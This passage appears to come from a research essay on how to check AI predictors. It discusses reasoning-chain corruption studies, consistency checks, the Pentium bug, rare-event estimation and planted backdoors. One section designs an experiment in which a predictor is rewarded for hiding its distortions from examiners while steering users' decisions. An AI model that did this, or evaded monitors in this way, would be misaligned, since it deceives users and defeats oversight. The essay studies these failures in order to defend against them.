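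Recovery took more writing, with eight of the nine models producing 9% to 32% more text after a wrong step than they had originally. The ninth wrote almost five times as much, but did so even after a harmless change. Sentences expressing doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", became more common right after a change and returned to their usual frequency within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, such sentences became about half as common as usual, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change.

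These problems were easy enough for even the smallest of the nine models. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found that models were much less robust on harder problems. They also started with problems that a model had solved, changed one step of the solution, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer became wrong.

| Model | School maths | Exam questions in many subjects | Harder reasoning puzzles |
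|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, trained to reason | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The figures for the puzzles may be too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample of Gemma's puzzle answers, human annotators judged 24% wrong, compared with 44% under the automatic scoring. The trend remained, with 15% wrong for the exam questions and none for school maths.

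The difficulty of the problem mattered far more than the kind of mistake. When Jia and Mu altered a number in Gemma's reasoning, the final answer became wrong 3.9% of the time in school maths and 64.5% of the time in longer arithmetic exercises. The size of the alteration hardly mattered, much as in strict deduction, where errors don't shrink with each step. In the arithmetic exercises, adding 1 to a number made the answer wrong 68% of the time, slightly more often than doubling it and adding 3.

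Both studies tested models that are small by the standards of late 2026. The strongest current models may recover from all of these mistakes, but if recovery depends on how hard a problem is for the particular model, they should still be vulnerable on problems near the limit of their abilities.

### Early mistakes and late ones

The experiments mostly show that early mistakes do more harm than late ones, the reverse of what would happen if an error faded a little with each step. In Jia and Mu's study, a mistake a quarter of the way through spoiled 33.5% of Gemma's answers, compared with 27.4% for one halfway through and 22.5% for one three quarters of the way through. The share of answers that became wrong was 19.7% when one or two steps were left and 41.0% when nine or more were left.

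Differences between the problems, rather than the distance, may explain part of this, since longer reasoning often goes with different kinds of question. Among cases with three or four steps left, mistakes in the middle did less harm than early or late ones. Still, von Recum and colleagues also found early changes more damaging, and *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports a large drop in accuracy after a slight change to a number in the first step. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) instead argues for "late-stage fragility". Both patterns could occur, because a late mistake affects fewer steps but leaves the model less time to notice it.

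A judge reading the reasoning may also overlook late additions. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that GPT-4o approved 48.6% of answers when it saw the original reasoning, 18.4% when extra statements were inserted at the beginning, and 39.2% when they were inserted at the end. A distortion just before the conclusion might therefore be close to the decision and also harder for this kind of judge to notice.

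### When the answer doesn't change

An unchanged answer can mean that the model found and corrected the mistake, or that it never relied on the faulty step. In Jia and Mu's school maths problems, Gemma explicitly corrected the mistake in only 1.6% of cases. In 94.5%, it carried on to the right answer as if the mistake weren't there.

It is hard to say how often models repair mistakes overall. Jia and Mu sorted the outcomes with another language model, which counted 26.9% of all Gemma's cases as corrections. Human annotators thought that was too many. The share of unchanged answers that the sorting model attributed to ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. Only the division between right and wrong final answers was stable.

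A better test would remove the model's other ways of reaching the answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a version that hides the original question, so the model has to answer from the corrupted reasoning alone. A model that still answers correctly must have found the mistake, or at least enough correct material around it.

The same ambiguity would affect a predictor that works through the Explainer. Suppose the Explainer proposes "the recipient can obtain the ingredients", and the predictor's estimate of harm stays at 1% whether the context says this is true or false. An examiner could check the statement thoroughly and learn nothing about the 1%. If the estimate depends on the statement, checking the statement is useful, but a mistake in it can also change the guardrail's decision. So before checking the intermediate statements, the examiner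 should alter them one at a time to see which ones change the answer.

### Consistency as a substitute for waiting

All these experiments began with an answer the researchers knew to be right. Researchers can't do this with forecasts, because the outcome isn't known yet. Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether inconsistency could be an early sign of inaccuracy. They built a system that generates forecasting questions, combines them into logically related sets, puts them to a language model and measures how badly the answers conflict.

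They measure a conflict by the profit a gambler could be sure of making from it, as in the stock forecasts. For example, if a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election, a gambler who sells a one-dollar bet on each party for 60 cents keeps at least 20 cents. This puts violations of different kinds of logical relationship on a common scale.

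Paleka and Sudhir then compared these measurements with the models' *Brier scores*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The consistency measures correlated with the Brier scores, so an examiner can get some idea of a forecaster's accuracy before the outcomes are known. They also released a set of questions that will be resolved in 2028. Potash's 2026 tests support the same conclusion.

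But a correlation like this is weak evidence about any single answer. A forecaster can have a good average and still make one consequential mistake, as the medical networks did. And once developers train a model to be consistent, its answers may agree more with each other without becoming more accurate, like those of the predictor that raised all 50 estimates for the vaccine seal.

Replacing a set of conflicting probabilities with the nearest consistent set, measured by squared distance, does guarantee a lower total squared error, whatever happens. In the election example, if we assume that one of the two parties must win, the nearest consistent answers are 50% and 50%. The total squared error drops from 0.52 to 0.50 whichever party wins.

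The guarantee applies only to the total. If the 60% for the Democrats was right and the other answer was wrong, the repair has made a good forecast worse. Someone who would act on any probability above 55% now makes the wrong choice.

Repairing a buried inconsistency may change the answers too little to help. In the ring of twenty drugs, every answer is 0.97, and the total is 0.40 too high. The nearest consistent set lowers each answer by 0.02. This leaves the false answer at 0.95, although the posterior is at most 0.57. The doctor still prescribes the drug that may be the most dangerous. The repair is guaranteed to reduce the total squared error by only 0.008.

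### A predictor trained to hide its errors

None of these experiments used a predictor trained to put its distortions where checking takes a lot of work and decisions depend on the answer. The noise in the medical networks was random. The attacker in the radon case aimed at a decision but didn't have to answer follow-up questions. The debaters who concealed flaws in physics arguments did have to answer them, but they were people, and nobody could measure how far their claims departed from a known posterior.

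To test such a predictor, researchers need a setting where they can calculate the posterior. They could build a Bayesian network small enough to solve exactly, generate training data from it, and choose 1,000 queries on which a simulated user acts, each with its own decision threshold. They would then train a predictor on the usual objective, plus a reward for each action it changes and a penalty whenever an examiner finds an inconsistency by comparing up to k linked answers. Training separate predictors with k set to 3, 10, 30 and 100 would show how much steering each level of checking prevents.

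The main result would be the number of actions that each predictor changes without being caught. The researchers should also measure how much searching an examiner not involved in the training needs to do to find an inconsistency, since a predictor may learn to evade one set of checks. To measure how much hiding inconsistencies worsens a predictor's performance, they would compare its loss on the original training objective with that of an honestly trained predictor of the same size.

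If remoteness makes distortions harmless, the number of changed actions should fall towards zero as k increases, or the extra loss from hiding them should rise steeply. If it doesn't, the predictor trained with k = 100 should still change many actions at little extra loss, and the new examiner should need far more than 100 comparisons to notice the distortions. The result may well depend on how closely the facts are connected, as it did in the experiment with two correlated factors, so the researchers should repeat the test with sparse and dense networks.

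A predictor rewarded for hiding its errors can show only what is possible. Bengio and colleagues' argument is about ordinary training, which offers no such reward. To test it, the researchers would train many predictors on the original objective alone and record where their remaining distortions lie. They could then randomly reassign the same distortions among queries that come up about equally often, and count how many actions change under each arrangement. If the real arrangement changes more actions than the random ones, and the examiner has more trouble finding the distortions responsible, then training favours harmful, hidden errors even without a reward for hiding them.

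## Rare faults in systems in use: when a remote query gets asked

Almost every Pentium processor that Intel had shipped by the end of 1994 got some divisions wrong. The chip worked out a quotient digit by digit, looking up each digit in a table, and five of the table's entries were missing. For two random numbers, the chance of a wrong answer was about one in nine billion. Intel and IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, still reached very different conclusions about how often a user would get a wrong answer. A predictor with distortions that rare might therefore be less safe to use than it seems.

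### Two estimates of the same flaw

Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer about once in 27,000 years, assuming 1,000 divisions a day and that all patterns of digits are equally likely. IBM Research (1994) estimated once every 24 days, about 400,000 times as often.

IBM didn't dispute the figure of one in nine billion for random numbers, but people rarely divide random numbers. The chip failed only if the divisor, written in binary, began in one of five ways and continued with a long run of 1s. Very few numbers have this pattern, but ordinary arithmetic produces them surprisingly often. For example, dividing by 3 is safe, but a computer can't store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly, so subtracting 1.1 from 4.1 can give a number very slightly below 3, which has the pattern. IBM estimated that about one divisor in 1,000 in everyday work was at risk and that dividing by one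 of these would go wrong about once in 100,000 times, which gives about one error in 100 million divisions.

IBM also assumed that the user does 4.2 million divisions a day, because a spreadsheet can do thousands a second while recalculating. Gwennap objected in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, and a division that came out right once will come out right again. The user would need millions of different numbers a day to have 4.2 million separate chances of an error. Gwennap added that whole numbers, the most common inputs, can't trigger the flaw directly, so even one in 100 million was probably an extreme upper limit.

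The two estimates therefore differed only in their assumptions about the divisions people do. The kind of numbers being divided accounts for a factor of about 90, and the number of divisions for a factor of 4,200. Intel had already run over a trillion test cases, but more testing of the chip wouldn't have shown which numbers people divide or how often.

In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) measured how much the error rate depends on the inputs. In one test, a program started with the number 1 and kept adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing the numbers it had already produced. In another, Pratt took two whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each, and divided one by the other.

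| Numbers divided | How often the answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| Random digits (Intel) | 1 in 9 billion |
| Results of everyday decimal arithmetic (IBM) | 1 in 100 million |
| Results of random arithmetic starting from 1 (Pratt) | 1 in 4 million |
| Whole numbers up to 100, each reduced by a millionth (Pratt) | 1 in 400, counting only errors of at least one part in a million |

Pratt's first program also reused its wrong results. At one point it produced about 150 million numbers without a new discrepancy. Then a new error combined with a leftover from an old one, and about 1,700 wrong numbers followed before the discrepancies stopped again. A long run without new discrepancies was therefore poor evidence that the earlier errors had disappeared.

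The Pentium's division flaw probably never mattered to most users. In IBM's own example, a calculation of yearly pay gave $43,690.53 instead of $43,690.67, and hardly any decision depends on 14 cents. Gwennap agreed with Intel about ordinary users, but expected engineers who do 100 million divisions a day to get a wrong answer about every three months, with nothing to warn them. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, doubted that anyone could feasibly assess the risk to users as a whole.

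The mathematician Thomas Nicely found the flaw while studying twin primes, because his program also counted all the primes up to certain limits and he could check those counts against published figures. In June 1994, according to Dr. Dobb's, one of his counts disagreed with the published one. He suspected his own program and then a faulty compiler before he traced the error to the chip.

Intel initially tried to replace the chip only for people who needed a new one. Pratt reports that this proved unreliable, so the company couldn't tell which customers would do the dangerous divisions. It eventually offered replacements to everyone, at a cost of $475 million, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024).

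### A wrong formula behind a famous average

The Pentium's fault affected inputs that few people used, but a fault can also stay hidden for years in a figure that many people use. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth in 20 rich countries since 1946 had averaged between 2.8% and 4.1% a year when public debt was below 90% of national income, but −0.1% when debt was higher. The budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013 cited this finding as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth.

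The calculation was in an unpublished spreadsheet, which Herndon, Ash and Pollin received from Reinhart and Rogoff in April 2013. They report in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013) that a formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The error was only one step from the headline figure, but it had gone uncorrected for three years.

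Herndon and colleagues put the correct average for high-debt countries at 2.2%, though the formula explains little of the difference. They also objected that Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and had given every country the same weight, however many years it had spent in high debt. The table shows how these problems interact.

| What remains uncorrected | Average growth with debt above 90% |
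|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2% |
| Formula only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weights only | 1.9% |
| Missing years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a small copying error | −0.1% |

Each problem alone lowers the average by 0.3 percentage points, so someone who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered much. Together they lower it by 2.2 percentage points, mostly because of New Zealand. Without the missing years, New Zealand's only year of high debt is 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Because countries are weighted equally, that one year counts as much as Britain's 19 years of high debt.

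In their *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) admitted the formula error and agreed that it had lowered the average by about 0.3 points. In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) called the error minor and defended equal weights as a normal way to stop any one country from dominating the result. He said he and Reinhart had always preferred the median, which a single extreme year affects less. The published median was 1.6% for high-debt countries, compared with 2.9% for those just below the 90% line. In the corrected tables, the high-debt median rises to 1.9% or 2.5%, depending on which of two sources they use for New Zealand's growth. Rogoff maintains that high debt still goes with slower growth. Herndon and colleagues reply that no sharp drop at 90% remains.

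The buried formula error changed the headline figure, but it probably didn't change what anyone concluded from it. If Reinhart and Rogoff had corrected only the formula, they would have reported average growth of 0.3% instead of −0.1%, which still looks like a collapse. The missing years and the weights distorted the figure more, and readers couldn't easily see those either. It is much harder to say whether any government would have acted differently on the right figure.

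### Enough queries to reach a rare failure

Even if a fault affects only rare queries, people may still act on the wrong answers it produces. With enough users, somebody will ask one of those queries by chance. A search for the best option can also lead straight to one, and someone may have planted the fault deliberately.

Volume is the easiest of these to study in language models, which choose their words partly at random and so can answer the same question differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several small models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words partly at random and received each request 10,000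 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

Asking every query 10,000 times takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues used a method called *importance sampling*. They altered a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered copy. In 500 tries, the copy gives about 50 harmful answers. Each counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimate is 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. In practice, harmful answers don't all become more likely by the same factor, and the estimate becomes unreliable if the copy rarely produces a kind of failure that is common in the original.

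Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, used a similar method for events as rare as one in a billion, which could still happen often if a billion people ran AI agents all the time. They trained the altered copy to produce the event, without using examples of it. For events rarer than one in ten million in the small model GPT-2, they could then estimate the probability from 128 samples, typically to within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample from the original model and put more of the effort into half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

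These methods estimate how often one request leads to a failure. But if a predictor gives the same answer every time, repeating a query reveals nothing new, and the risk comes from the variety of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied a closer problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured how likely each of several hundred queries was to produce a bad answer, then used the ten worst to forecast the worst query in a much larger set.

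The forecast relies on a regular pattern in how the risk from the worst query grows with the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a bad answer once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in a thousand. The second probability is the square root of the first. If the pattern continues, each further tenfold increase in queries takes the square root again, which gives about 3% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 18% for the worst of 100,000. A developer who tested only the first 1,000 would probably have seen no bad answers.

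Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. They also tested forecasts for sets up to 1,000 times as large as the sample. An examiner could try the same method on a predictor by measuring coherence gaps for a thousand groups of linked queries and forecasting the largest gap among a million. The method would still miss any distortion that creates no gap.

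The forecasts also rely on the assumption that people will keep asking the same kinds of question, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. Intel made a similar assumption about the divisions its users would perform.

### Searching for the best option

Suppose a chemist uses a predictor to estimate how likely each of 10,000 compounds is to cause serious injury, and develops the one with the lowest estimate. The predictor wrongly reports almost no risk for one compound in 10,000, on average, so someone who asks about a single random compound has a 0.01% chance of getting such a false answer. But the chemist will choose one of these compounds whenever the list contains any, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. With 1,000 compounds the probability would be about 10%, and with 100,000 it would be almost certain to happen.

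Anyone who picks the option with the best estimate, as the chemist does, tends to pick one whose estimate is too good, even without trying to exploit the predictor. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, even though no single estimate is biased. With 10 options the average excess is 1.5 standard deviations, and with 10,000 it is 3.9. The excess from ordinary errors therefore grows only slowly as the search gets bigger. Rare, very large errors are more dangerous, because a big enough search will nearly always find one.

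Smith and Winkler propose using the rules of probability to adjust each estimate for its reliability. If the chemist had the posterior, the chosen compound would on average be exactly as safe as its estimate suggested, however long the list was. So the curse comes entirely from the distortions. The epistemic caution that Bengio and colleagues prove limits the share of all answers that are overconfident. It doesn't remove the curse, because the chemist acts on the answer most likely to be overconfident.

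Programs that plan with a learned model of the world run into the same problem. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what happens next in a version of the video game Doom where the player dodges fireballs for as long as possible. They then trained a second program to play inside the network's predictions instead of the real game. This program found a way of moving that stopped the imaginary monsters from firing. Its average score was 2,086 in the imaginary game but only 193 in the real one, slightly worse than the 210 of a player that moved at random.

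The imaginary monsters rarely failed to fire until the second program started searching for high scores. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the network's predictions more random, the program could no longer rely on this fault. Its score in the imaginary game fell to 918, but its score in the real game rose to 1,092.

Kurutach and colleagues (2018) found in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that programs trained using a learned model tend to exploit situations for which the model had too little data. Their method used several separately trained models, so that a plan had to work in more than one of them.

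That should also help the chemist. If a second predictor's errors are as rare as the first's and independent of them, both will be wrong about only one compound in 100 million. A search through 10,000 compounds will then end in an error about once in 10,000 searches, instead of 63% of the time. The second predictor only has to check the top compound, then the next one if that fails. But predictors that learned from the same data may well share their errors, in which case the second one adds little.

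Searching can help an examiner too. After Nicely announced the Pentium flaw, the chip designer Tim Coe modeled it and used the model to find much larger errors than Nicely had. The most famous came from dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727. Multiplying the Pentium's result by 3,145,727 gave 4,195,579, which is 256 too low. A random test would have been very unlikely to find this error.

### Correcting a fault without finding it

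Someone who trains a model can also plant a fault that only a secret trigger activates. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some of these faults are undetectable by any efficient test.

An examiner who can't find a fault may still be able to keep it out of the answers. *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993) gives a method for doing this when faults are rare. It protects every user, including one who always asks the worst possible question. The method is the best reply to the worry that search or a hidden trigger will lead to a rare fault, but it works only for certain kinds of question.

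Suppose a program is meant to multiply any whole number from 0 to 99 by 3 and keep the last two digits. It is right for every number except 40, where it returns 77 instead of 20. It is wrong on 1% of inputs, but a user who needs the answer for 40 gets the wrong one every time.

The function is *linear*, which means that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any two numbers. The user can pick a random number r, ask the program for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract to get f(x). If x is 40 and r is 85, then x + r is 125, or 25 after dropping the first digit. The program correctly returns 75 for 25 and 55 for 85, so f(40) is 75 − 55 = 20.

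This fails only if one of the two queries is 40. For every x, each query taken alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so each has a 1% chance of hitting the fault, and the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. The user can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the majority answer. With five repetitions, the chance of a wrong answer is below one in 12,000, and with eleven it is about one in 37 million.

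Software makers dealt with the Pentium flaw in a related way. A quotient stays the same if we multiply both numbers by the same amount, so their programs checked for dangerous divisors and rescaled both numbers before dividing. Gwennap put the slowdown at less than 5%. This repair works only if someone knows which divisors are dangerous. Multiplying both numbers by a random amount wouldn't require that knowledge, and it should bring the error rate close to the one in nine billion for random numbers, whatever the user divides. The dispute between Intel and IBM about what people do with spreadsheets would then hardly matter.

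Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's method requires the program to be right on most inputs. If the program multiplied everything by 4 instead of 3, its answers would still be consistent with each other, and every repetition of the method would return the same wrong result.

### Which questions allow this

The method extends to other mathematical functions whose values at different points determine each other. A formula involving cubes, for example, needs four random queries instead of two, so a program wrong on 1% of inputs gives a wrong result up to 4% of the time. More complicated formulas need more queries, and with enough of them the simple majority vote stops working.

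Some questions about the world have a similar structure, because differences in age, height, price or risk add up. Suppose a program estimates how many more injuries per thousand patients one drug causes than another, and it is wrong only about drugs 1 and 20. A doctor can compare each of them with a random third drug and subtract one estimate from the other. This gives the right answer from two estimates, whereas the examiner had to compare twenty for the ring of drugs. But if the program underestimates drug 1 in every comparison, using a third drug doesn't help, because one of the two queries still involves drug 1.

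The random number in the linear function avoids this problem because it completely disguises the original question. A program that receives only x + r can't treat x differently from any other number. Most questions about the world can't be disguised this way. For example, we can't work out how dangerous a toxin is from the dangers of randomly chosen substances.

The rules of probability also let an examiner split one query into two, but this probably wouldn't help. For any statement B, the probability of harm equals the probability of "harm and B" plus the probability of "harm and not B". The examiner could choose B at random, for instance "the recipient owns a car", and add the two answers. But both answers are still about harm from the same toxin, so a false belief about the toxin would probably distort both.

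Rewording a question is a weaker kind of disguise. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent changes of wording can raise or lower the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If a guardrail's error depends on one particular wording, the system could ask the predictor the query in ten random wordings and use the median. An agent that had searched for such a wording would then lose most of its advantage. The median wouldn't correct an error about the subject itself, because all ten wordings would share it.

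Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) applied Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's idea to machine learning in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They prove that a user can sometimes remove the effect of planted faults without detecting them or looking inside the model. For example, if the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, the user can work out the answer at the point of interest by querying the model at other points.

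Whether this condition holds depends on the world, so developers can't meet it by training the model differently. It may hold for the price of a house, which rises fairly steadily with floor area. It is much less likely to hold for the toxicity of a compound, since a small change to a molecule can make a harmless substance poisonous.
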